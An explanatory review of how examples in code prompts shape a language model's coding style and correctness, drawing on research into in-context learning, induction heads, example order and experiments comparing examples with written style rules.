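# Choosing Examples for Code Prompts: Effects on Coding Style and Generalisation

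## What examples in a code prompt are, and what coding style means

A code prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model to get code back. The simplest is a bare request, such as "write a function that sorts these records by date". Many prompts also include one or more examples before the request. An example is a piece of finished code, usually paired with the request it answers, that guides the model. In papers, examples are also called demonstrations or shots.

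Examples affect a model's output through in-context learning, which is the model's adaptation to the content of its prompt. The model continues the text in a way that fits the examples. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. A prompt does not change these weights, so the next prompt starts from the same ones.

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no example, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds a few. For GPT-3, a few typically meant 10 to 100, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) it could read at once. The numbers have changed since then. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei,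 Cosdan and colleagues, 2025), a study of translation between programming languages, counts 5 and 25 examples as few-shot and 125 and 625 as many-shot. In most recent work, "few" can fairly be taken to mean a handful of examples and "many" to mean hundreds.

Brown and colleagues saw advantages in prompting both with and without examples, and these apply to code too. An instruction alone can leave the format open. Someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" must guess at the columns, and one example would settle them. But they also list avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of zero-shot prompting. If the prompt has no examples, the model can't pick up accidental patterns from them.

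### A request with one example

Here is a one-shot prompt in full. It opens with a solved request and ends with the request that the model has to answer.

```
Write a Python function find_emails(emails, names) that returns the
addresses of the named people, in order. Leave out anyone without an address.

def find_emails(emails, names):
    found_emails = []
    for name in names:
        try:
            found_emails.append(emails[name])
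        except KeyError:
            continue
    return found_emails

Write a Python function find_prices(prices, items) that returns the
prices of the listed items, in order. Leave out any item without a price.
```

In this code, `emails` is a dictionary, a table that maps each name to an address. Python raises a `KeyError` when a program looks up a name that is not in the dictionary. The function catches that error and moves on to the next name. The prompt would be zero-shot without the first request and its solution.

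Whoever chose this example probably meant to show that the answer should be a plain function with no text around it. The example also spells out its variable names in lower case with underscores, builds the list in an explicit loop, handles a missing name by catching an error, and has no comments. An incidental feature is a property that the examples share but that the person who chose them did not mean to require. Incidental features are hard to identify from a single example, because all its properties count as shared and nothing in the prompt marks which ones matter.

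The pool is the collection of available examples, and the example set is the group used in one prompt. Retrieval means automatically selecting examples from the pool for each new request, usually by their similarity to it. Coverage is how many of the relevant structures or styles appear in the example set.

### Three things called "examples"

The e-mail function above is an example in Brown and colleagues' sense, a request paired with its solution. This is the kind of example that a person most obviously chooses for its style. In *How to Ask the AI*, a survey of prompting for ordinary users, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend such examples for code because they steer a model toward particular patterns, framework conventions and APIs (the sets of functions that libraries offer to other programs). Their sample prompt contains a JavaScript function that fetches data in a particular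 way and a request for a similar function for the weather.

Programmers also use "example" for an input-output test, such as this one:

```python
find_prices({"tea": 3}, ["tea", "jam"]) == [3]
```

This line specifies what the function must return for one input. It clears up an ambiguity in the request, since a reader might have expected a zero or a gap where the price of jam should be. But it contains none of the function's body, so it cannot show whether to catch an error or check beforehand. Tests of this kind are common in the prompts of HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems for measuring code generation, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. One problem asks for a list with every element increased by 1, and its description includes the example of `[1, 2, 3]` becoming `[2, 3, 4]`.

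Lastly, the existing code in a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) is a precedent that can act as an example, although nobody picked it as one. A coding agent (a model that opens, edits and runs files by itself) reads some of this code before writing its own and may imitate it.

These are easy to mix up. In *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the "few-shot examples" are input-output tests, although the title makes it look like the first paper to read for someone choosing examples. Each prompt consists of a description in words and some tests, and the experiments concern which tests to include. One method picks the tests that the model would have been least likely to write. The other trains a small neural network to predict which tests will help.

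The main measure is the perplexity of a reference solution to the problem, which is lower when the model assigns that solution a higher probability. For CodeLlama, a code model with 7 billion parameters, adding the best test reduced perplexity from 3.21 to 1.76, while adding the median test reduced it only to 3.15. For a function that finds the prime factors of a number, the factors of 1000 were a far more useful test than those of 83, which is prime. The two selection methods raised CodeLlama's rate of correct programs by 5.7 and 5.1 percent on average, so it is worth choosing tests that make the request more specific. All five models were small even by the standards of 2024, and the sizes of these gains are out of date.

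The experiments reveal very little about style, because the tests show no code to imitate and Xu and colleagues measured no stylistic property of the output. Perplexity would be a poor measure of style anyway. It depends on the exact text of one reference solution, so a model that favours an equally correct program in another style scores worse. Xu and colleagues explain in a footnote that methods for selecting examples in ordinary in-context learning do not work in their setting. Their advice on choosing tests also does not carry over to choosing solved requests.

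### The same behaviour, written differently

Below are two answers to the request about prices. A model that followed the e-mail example closely might write this:

```python
def find_prices(prices, items):
    found_prices = []
    for item in items:
        try:
            found_prices.append(prices[item])
        except KeyError:
            continue
    return found_prices
```

And this is just as good an answer:

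```python
def find_prices(prices, items):
    return [prices[itemName] for itemName in items if itemName in prices]
```

The two functions return the same list for any ordinary dictionary, but they differ in naming, control flow and error handling. One uses underscores in names, while the other uses a capital letter inside the word. Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps and the constructs that set that order; here, one function uses a loop of several lines and the other a single expression. To handle errors, the longer version tries the lookup and catches the failure, which Python programmers call "easier to ask for forgiveness than permission". The shorter one checks first, which they call "look before you leap". Microsoft's *Idiomatic Python* (2016) presents asking for forgiveness as idiomatic in Python, though surprising to people from other languages. Python's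 official glossary, quoted in Real Python's *LBYL vs EAFP*, describes it as a "common Python coding style".

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, define coding style as a personal habit in writing source code. They compared programs from five models with human solutions line by line and found 24 types of difference in five groups: formatting, the meaning of names and comments, expressions and statements, control flow, and fault tolerance. This is the most detailed classification of coding style, but part of it is not strictly about style. The paper's example of fault tolerance compares a function that crashes when its input is zero with one that catches the error and prints a message. These functions behave differently, and a request that mentions zero may well rule one of them out.

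A narrower definition works better for judging examples. Coding style consists of the choices that leave the required behaviour unchanged: naming, layout, comments, control flow, error handling, data representation, and the way a program divides its work into functions. The name `find_prices` is not a style choice here, because the request prescribes it and any test would call the function by that name. The two answers are also not equivalent for every input. Python's `defaultdict` is a dictionary that creates missing entries on demand. Given one that fills in zeros, the longer function would return a price of 0 for jam and the shorter one would leave jam out. If the request covers such inputs, the choice between catching and checking is no longer a matter of style.

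Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Precedent or Intent?* by fixing the requirement first. They built pairs of implementations that pass the same tests but differ in choices such as whether a field is named `project_id` or `projectId`, or whether an identifier is sent as the number 1 or the text "1". A program that receives the data could detect the last difference, but it counts as a free choice because the task and its tests allow either.

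A model's default style is the one it uses when nothing in its context suggests another. When Zhu and colleagues removed all the relevant code from a small project, four current agents from two companies chose the same option within each of six pairs in 359 of 360 runs. An example that matches the default will therefore look effective even if it has no effect.

### Separate scores for correctness and style

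Researchers once graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that a problem has a large space of equivalent programs and that resemblance to one of them misses the rest. They ran the generated code against unit tests instead, small checks that call a function and compare its result with the expected one. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* generated programs passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generate *n* programs for a problem, count the *c* that pass, and average this expression over all problems:

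$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. With *k* = 1, the expression reduces to *c*/*n*. So pass@1 is the share of tasks whose first generated program passes its tests or, with several attempts per task, the average chance that a single attempt passes. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues instead use "Pass@1" for the share of programs that compile, which is a much weaker standard.

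Unit tests are a good measure of correctness precisely because they treat equivalent programs alike, and for the same reason they are blind to style. A second number has to supply what they miss. The adoption rate is the share of generated programs that use a given style option, for instance catching an error instead of checking first. Suppose a model answers 100 requests like the one about prices. Without an example, 80 programs pass their tests and 10 catch the error. With the e-mail example, 80 pass and 90 catch it. Pass@1 is 0.8 both times, and the adoption rate has gone from 0.1 to 0.9. (As Zhu and colleagues calculate it, the rate leaves out programs that use neither option or both, so the denominator needs a look before comparing figures across papers.)

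Correct programs do vary this much in practice. Wang and colleagues kept only programs that passed every test, then manually removed 286 that were still wrong. Of the remaining programs, 66 to 90 percent, depending on the model, differed in style from the human solution. The models, GPT-4 and four smaller ones, are old now, but the point about tests does not depend on them.

People who use code care about how it is written as well as whether it works. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt that asks for Fibonacci numbers using a loop. A recursive function, one that calls itself, passes the tests but ignores the instruction. They scored 31 models on correctness and on how well they followed such instructions, then compared the scores with public votes on which model writes better code. A combination of the two scores matched the votes better than either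 did alone. Adding five such instructions to a prompt also lowered pass@1 by about 6 percent on average, although none of them asked for different behaviour. Measuring only how often a model adopts a house style could miss a loss of that size.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of three open-source projects review code changes that had passed automated tests and were written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of these changes, after an adjustment for how often they turned down human changes that the projects had accepted (about a third). Some rejections concerned style and repository standards, but others concerned code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem. The figure therefore doesn't measure bad style alone, and passing tests is imperfect evidence even of correctness.

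### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

An example set narrows a model's output when the programs the model writes with it vary less in style than those it writes without it. People choosing examples need to know when the model will pick up only what they intended, and when it will keep to a single style that nobody asked for.

Narrowing is often the whole purpose. A team with a house style (conventions that all its code must follow) wants every new function to look like the old ones, so an adoption rate near 100 percent is a success.

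Unwanted narrowing can make code incorrect. Suppose the next request is for a function that returns the prices of the listed items, and it requires the program to stop with an error if any price is missing. A model that copies its examples' pattern of catching the error and continuing will write a function that silently drops the item. This incidental feature of the examples is now a bug, and pass@1 will fall if the tests include a missing price. The problem is one of generalisation, or whether what a model takes from its examples also works on requests unlike them.

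Examples can also make other valid styles disappear while the code keeps working. Suppose a programmer whose file uses short expressions and names like `itemName` asks for one more function. The model writes the long loop and underscored names from the example set, and every test passes. The adoption rate can be 90 percent whether the team required that style or just happened to have an example that used it. To tell the two apart, whoever chooses the examples has to decide which of their features are requirements before looking at what the model writes.

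## How examples teach features nobody meant to teach

A small set of examples always fits many rules. Suppose a prompt contains three functions that spell out their variable names, have no comments and return early. The first version below returns early, which means it leaves the function as soon as it meets a special case. The second has a single return at the end.

```python
def add_tax(price):
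    if price is None:
        return None
    return price * 1.2

def add_tax(price):
    result = None
    if price is not None:
        result = price * 1.2
    return result
```

Whoever chose the three functions may have cared only about the names, only about the early returns, or about both. All three examples fit each of these possibilities. Researchers call such examples underspecified. The model's training determines which of the shared features it is likely to continue.

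### Inferring a rule from examples

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) describes this guess in terms of probability. It starts from the premise that documents are coherent. A short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can predict biographies well only if it recognises one from its first few words. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that holds a document together its concept. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model uses the same ability to identify the concept behind both lines, and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

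The prediction is then an average over all the concepts the model has learned, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its prior (how probable it was before the prompt) times how well it predicts the examples. Each new example multiplies in another factor, so if one concept predicts the examples slightly worse than another, its relative weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to outweigh the others as the number of examples grows, at least for text from a simple kind of random process. The proof assumes that the training data contained the concept and that each example adds more information about it than the unnatural jumps between examples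 remove.

They then trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training text had only one concept, and the models failed on concepts absent from their training text. On this account, examples pick out a rule the model already has more than they teach a new one.

The artificial text contained no code, but the idea extends fairly naturally to source files, which are also coherent. If the first function in a file catches a `KeyError`, the fifth probably does too, and a model trained on many such files will predict them better if it treats style as consistent within a file. Code examples are also long, and nearly every line gives some evidence about style, whether or not anyone chose the example for its style.

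### A toy model of early returns

Numbers make the size of the effect easier to see. The ones below come from a toy model with invented figures, and they don't measure any real system. Suppose the prior probability of the rule "every program must return early" is 0.1. If there is no such rule, half of all programs return early anyway. After *n* examples that all return early, the probability of the rule is

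$$P_n=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{\,n}}$$

The next program is certain to return early if the rule holds and has a 1/2 chance of doing so otherwise, so its overall chance of returning early is $P_n + (1-P_n)/2$.

| Examples, all with early returns | Probability of the rule | Chance that the next program returns early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

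After three examples, the rule is still slightly less likely than not, but about three in four programs will already return early. One counterexample, a function that could have returned early and didn't, refutes the rule and brings the chance of an early return back to 0.5, however many examples came before it.

The same arithmetic explains why a single example can't separate the feature its chooser intended from accidental ones. One example doubles the odds on the early-return rule, from 1:9 to 2:9. It also doubles the odds on every other rule it fits, as long as the feature that rule describes would otherwise appear in half of all programs. Any difference between the intended and accidental features therefore has to come from the prior. More examples of the same kind don't help, since five of them multiply both sets of odds by 32. Telling two features apart requires an example that has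 one and lacks the other, which is the basic argument for varied examples.

Adding examples reduces the number of accidental agreements if the examples are independent. If programmers made 32 style choices, each with two options, by tossing a coin, then with one example all 32 choices would look like possible rules. Three examples would agree on about eight of them by chance, and five examples on about two. Real examples often come from one author or one project, and those will agree on far more.

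The toy model predicts that an odd habit in an example will spread more easily than a common one. If only 5 percent of programs would have some quirk by chance, a single example with that quirk raises the probability that the quirk is a rule from 0.1 to 0.69.

### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built deliberately ambiguous prompts. In one, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. They gave 16 such examples, eight for each label, to two versions of GPT-3, then asked about texts on which the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

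The original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both strongly favoured sentiment. On another task, the label could stand for either the logical relation between two sentences or their genre, which was government documents or fiction. The original used genre 88 percent of the time, and the instruction-trained version used it 29 percent of the time. The two versions learned different rules from the same examples, so nobody could have predicted the outcome from the examples alone.

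Counterexamples also worked less well than in the toy model. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the alternative rule, such as genre or text length. Averaged over all tasks, this raised the share of the instruction-trained version's answers that matched the alternative rule from 31 to 52 percent. A strong prior can evidently persist despite eight counterexamples. The percentages don't transfer to code prompts, because these models are obsolete and the tasks involved sorting texts into two classes. But current models do have strong priors about coding style, as Zhu and colleagues showed when they found nearly uniform defaults.

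More recent tests use coin flips, because the correct answer is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a series of flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Three flips improved their estimates a good deal, though some error remained even after 100. In one test, the coin changed from 75 percent heads to 25 percent halfway through. The models' estimates closely matched Bayes' rule with older flips given slightly less weight than newer ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors and little from faulty updating.

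*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters by showing them 100 coin flips, one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate of the probability of heads after *t* flips with *h* heads is $(1+h)/(2+t)$. The models' estimates moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1 when the coin was biased. If large models treat style in the same way, which nobody has shown, then after five matching examples they would return early even more often than the 0.89 in the table.

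A stricter objection is that language models' forecasts can drift, on average, as the models continue a sequence with their own predictions, which should not happen if they follow Bayes' rule. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found this drift in 2024 and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The paper also proposes a way to stabilise the models' predictions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) nonetheless develops a Bayesian account for large models in practical settings. For someone choosing examples, Bayes' rule is probably a good guide to the direction of an example's effect but a poor guide to its size.

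### Circuits that copy

Bayes' rule describes the output but doesn't identify the parts of the network that produce it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a component that, at each token, draws information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

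This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction head proper, uses those records to find the token that followed A last time and raises its probability. In the e-mail example from the previous section, `KeyError` immediately follows `except`, so once the model has written `except` in its new function, an induction head makes `KeyError` more likely.

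The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so it will promote an accidental feature as readily as a required one. Literal copying can't explain everything, since it would not turn `found_emails` into `found_prices`. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar circuits also do a fuzzy version of this, where the new A and B only resemble the old ones.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly became better at using their context, and removing the heads from small models took away much of that ability. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for large models is only correlational.

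Yin and Steinhardt (2025) corrected this account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, which compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task that the examples show, and adding that output to a model's computation can make the model do the task without examples. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

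The disagreement comes largely from what each team measured. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt counted correct answers to tasks. Both measures could be relevant to coding style. Writing `KeyError` after `except` is close to plain text prediction, while deciding to build a list in a loop is more like a task. This link to coding style is a guess, since Yin and Steinhardt used only natural-language tasks.

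Models also copy at more than one level. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found one set of induction heads that copies single tokens and another that copies units of meaning. With the token-level heads removed, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise repeat word for word. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that do something similar for abstract patterns, and relates them to function vectors. So renaming the variables in an example might remove only part of what a model can copy from it.

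Even literal copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small models tested, but switching off the strongest one in each model clearly reduced copying in only three. Switching off the multilayer perceptron in the same layer, a block that processes each token separately, reduced copying about as much or more.

### Form matters more than correct labels

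If examples mainly select something the model has already learned, some of their content should hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, each with two ways of scoring answers and 16 examples per prompt. In some prompts, they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative".

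This change lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, and the model still did much better than with no examples. Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When Min and colleagues broke up the format by showing texts without labels or labels without texts, the model did about as badly as with no examples, or worse.

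The form of examples very likely matters in code too. A model that picks up an example's layout even when the example's answer is wrong can also pick up its naming scheme or error-handling pattern, regardless of why they are there.

The result about labels should not carry over to code, so it doesn't justify using faulty code as an example. A label is one word from a short list, and the model has already learned what "negative" means. In code, the answer is a whole program, and a wrong one puts wrong lines in the prompt that the model can copy. Min and colleagues left generation tasks to future work, and their finding has exceptions even in classification, where random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases.

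### Repetition, position and order

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which mostly tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, found that the model favours whichever answer is most frequent in the prompt. This majority-label bias can make one example worse than none. When the model sorted texts into 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0 percent with no example to 25.9 percent with one, because it kept repeating the class of its only example.

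The model also showed a recency bias, favouring answers near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

One of their tests is closer to writing code, because the model had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. It completed factual statements such as "Obama was born in" after seeing four examples. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2 percent of the time, although only 24.7 percent of the correct answers appeared there. It overused the answers from the first two examples by 8 to 9 percentage points each, and those from the third and fourth by 14 and 16 points.

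This supports the idea that models carry over material from examples where it doesn't belong, but these answers were single words, while a program involves hundreds of choices. It is reasonable to expect models to give extra weight to the most common style in an example set, or to the style of the last example. Gupta and colleagues found that models give less weight to older coin flips, which is consistent with favouring the last example. But the evidence for both biases comes from other tasks, and applying it to coding style is an analogy.

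Recency bias makes the order of examples matter. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. On a sentiment task, some orders gave over 85 percent accuracy and others about 50 percent, no better than guessing. A good order for one model was often bad for another. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6 percent with the next size down. Some sets of examples did poorly in any order. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found that GPT-2 scored 33 percent on a news-sorting task with one random set of four examples, even in its best order, while another set reached 80 percent.

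Swings this large no longer occur, and those that did were in classification tasks. Lu and colleagues noticed that most of the failing prompts made the model give nearly every text the same label. A request for code has no short list of labels to choose from, so there is little reason to expect that swapping two examples would take a model from writing working programs to guessing.

Studies from 2025 find smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, on ten example sets in ten orders each. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when the order changed and about 2.3 when the examples changed. On mathematics problems, where the model writes out an answer, the choice of examples mattered about 46 percent more than their order. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context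 learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared several orders on two Llama models and one Mixtral model. Each model's average scores differed by less than 3 points between orders. Giving every class the same number of examples made a bigger difference for the rarest class, raising its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) by about 5 points.

Neither study tested code or looked at style. The result on mathematics is the nearest evidence, and it suggests that someone with limited time should choose which examples to include before working on their order. Order still matters when comparing example sets. If someone tries two sets in one order each and sees a difference of two points, the order may explain the difference rather than the examples.

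## Deciding between examples, a written rule and both

A prompt can control style without examples by stating a rule, such as "don't write docstrings" (a docstring is the description at the top of a Python function). This rule concerns only one feature, whereas an example without docstrings also has incidental features that the model may copy. It's therefore worth asking whether the task needs examples before collecting them. But a rule covers only what its author noticed and managed to put into words.

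### Examples against rules in one experiment

Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared the options directly. Bohr asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a Python command-line tool that finds CSV files (tables stored as plain text), checks their columns, calculates statistics and saves the results. The four groups, with 40 runs each, differed only in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's request. The control group had an empty system prompt. The rules group had instructions to keep code minimal, with no defensive checks unless the task required them and no docstrings where a function's purpose was obvious. The examples group had two short functions labelled as good code, and the last group had both the rules and the examples. In a second turn, Bohr gave the model its own program and asked for better readability, maintainability and error handling.

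| System prompt | Mean length (tokens) | Tokens added in second turn | Growth | Functions per file, first turn | Share with docstrings, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% | 3.17 | 99.6% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% | 4.41 | 99.5% |
| Rules | 1,113 | 175 | 16% | 1.99 | 37.9% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% | 2.21 | 28.0% |

The rules shortened the programs by more than half, and the examples by only a fifth. Adding the examples to the rules shortened the programs by a further 32 percent, a larger relative reduction than the examples produced alone. The examples may have helped to clarify what "minimal" meant, but Bohr's analysis did not test for such an interaction.

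More surprisingly, the model kept adding docstrings to almost everything it wrote, even though neither example function had one. Models therefore don't always copy what their examples share, since a strong default can persist even when both examples depart from it. The number of functions per file rose from 3.17 to 4.41, which Bohr attributes to the model imitating how the examples divide up the work. Someone who had picked these two functions to get rid of docstrings would have failed, and would have changed the program's structure instead.

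The rules discouraged defensive code, but checks per line rose from 0.049 in the control group to 0.064 with rules and 0.073 with both rules and examples. Bohr's explanation is that program length fell faster than the number of checks. If lines shrank in proportion to tokens, the number of checks fell by roughly 40 to 55 percent. A test of whether a rule has worked should therefore measure the number of checks as well as their density.

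Bohr concludes from the second turn that examples make the first program compact but do not restrain later growth, while rules do. This is right if growth is measured in tokens, since the examples group grew as much as the control group. In percentage terms, however, the groups with rules grew most. It isn't clear which measure is better, because adding error handling to a given task might take about the same number of lines however short the program is. The final lengths are easier to interpret. They averaged about 2,830 tokens for the control group, 2,300 with examples, 1,290 with rules and 890 with both, so the ranking from the first turn held. The first program may explain some of this, because the model had its own short or long code in its context when it wrote the second version.

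This result comes from one model, one task, one set of rules and two examples, and the examples were unusual. They came from the same task as the request, down to the column names, and one showed how to load a file in a single line with the pandas library, so part of the saving could have come from help with the task rather than a change in style. They were also tiny functions, which can't show what a short complete program looks like. A whole program might have been a much better example. The rules, by contrast, were explicit instructions to be brief, and brevity was the main thing Bohr measured.

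The experiment was also a weak test of correctness. A program passed if it produced a non-empty results file or printed some statistics for one five-row table, and 317 of 320 did.

### Whether examples make code more correct

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, built CodePromptEval, a set of 7,072 prompts, from 221 Python tasks, each with all 32 combinations of five prompting techniques. One technique is "few-shot", which here means two input-output tests in words, of the form "if the input is X, then the output is Y". Khojah and colleagues considered using solved requests instead but decided that they were impractical for users.

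The results therefore concern specification. The tests raised pass@1 significantly for GPT-4o and Llama 3, though not for Mistral. So did the function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters. GPT-4o scored 57.5 percent with its best combination, the signature plus tests, and 47.1 percent with the worst of the 32, a range of only about ten points. The benefit from tests agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a well-chosen test makes a request more specific.

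Including tests in the prompt also affected style, even though the tests contained no code. When prompts included tests, 71 percent of GPT-4o's correct functions lacked a docstring, compared with 22 percent for one combination of other techniques. That combination included a persona, an instruction to act as a developer who follows good coding practices. Tests also let a model solve harder tasks, so the two sets of correct functions differ, but Khojah and colleagues consider the gap too large for that to explain all of it.

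Examples in the form of solved requests did worse in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026), which tested 360 configurations of four open models on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. Each prompt had no examples, the same three general examples every time, or three examples retrieved for the request. The table shows pass@1 in Java with the shortest system prompt, when the model always chose its most probable next token.

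| Model | No examples | Three fixed examples | Three retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 32.6% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.6% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.4% | 7.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% |

The largest Qwen model solved 86 problems without examples and 16 with the fixed ones. It still did worse with the examples when given five tries per problem and some randomness in the sampling, solving 22.2 percent at least once, compared with 42.6 percent without them. In the corresponding Python test, neither kind of example changed any model's score by as much as two points.

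Written rules offset much of the harm from fixed examples. With fixed examples in the prompt, a rule to follow the given signature strictly raised the 32B model's score from 7.0 to 17.0 percent, and adding a rule about handling invalid input and errors raised it to 29.6 percent. But with the same two rules and no examples, the model scored 41.7 percent. All four models got their best Java result in this setting from a prompt without examples.

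Prompts with examples did better in one single-attempt comparison in Java. With random sampling, GPT-OSS-20B solved 44.8 percent of problems when given retrieved examples and the longest set of rules, against 42.6 percent with its best prompt without examples, a difference of five problems out of 230. Cheng and Mastropaolo ran significance tests only between system prompts, so this advantage could easily be noise, unlike the drop from 86 problems to 16.

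The paper suggests that larger code models already have strong conventions for writing Java, and that unfiltered examples introduce competing ones. This fits the results for the Qwen models, where the smallest lost least. The paper also attributes the difference between languages to Java's wordier syntax and stricter types. That is less convincing, because the retrieved Java and Python examples came from different collections and the Java ones may have been worse. The experiment is strong evidence against adding unfiltered examples, but weaker evidence against adding carefully chosen ones.

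Examples can make a model's code more similar to reference code but less likely to be correct. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation*, Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen (2026) gave two small models three retrieved examples of code for particular Python libraries. On tasks for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, StarCoder-1B's solutions became 11.7 points more similar to the reference code, but its pass@1 on a separate set of scikit-learn tasks fell from 13.2 to 4.6 percent. DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's pass@1 on that separate set fell from 32.9 to 29.6 percent, but rose from 30.5 to 39.6 percent on general Python problems.

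Models with about a billion parameters are a poor guide to what current models can do, and a third set of tasks, on image processing, had only ten problems. The StarCoder result still matters when judging an example set, because generated code that looks more like the house code may work less often.

### What stronger models get from examples

Mathematics gives clearer evidence of why examples might stop helping. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested open models on school and competition problems, with and without worked solutions in the prompt. Examples at first seemed to help on the school problems because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer. All the prompts asked for the answer in a box, but models without examples often wrote more text after it. When the program scored the boxed answer instead, zero-shot prompts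 matched or beat prompts with eight examples for most of the stronger models. Older and very small models, such as Llama 2 7B, still gained from examples.

The examples had mainly helped by showing the model the output format, and one written instruction plus a correct scoring program made that unnecessary. The same can easily happen with code. If a program extracts the model's answer from the surrounding text and fails whenever that text is in an unexpected place, an example will seem to improve the model's programming.

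Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that strong models largely ignore worked examples. In support, they found that replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this claim less well. It got 182 school problems wrong with examples and 183 without, but only 91 of these were the same problems. Its answers therefore depended on the prompt, even though its average score barely changed. Something similar is likely with code prompts, so equal pass@1 scores don't mean that the examples had no effect.

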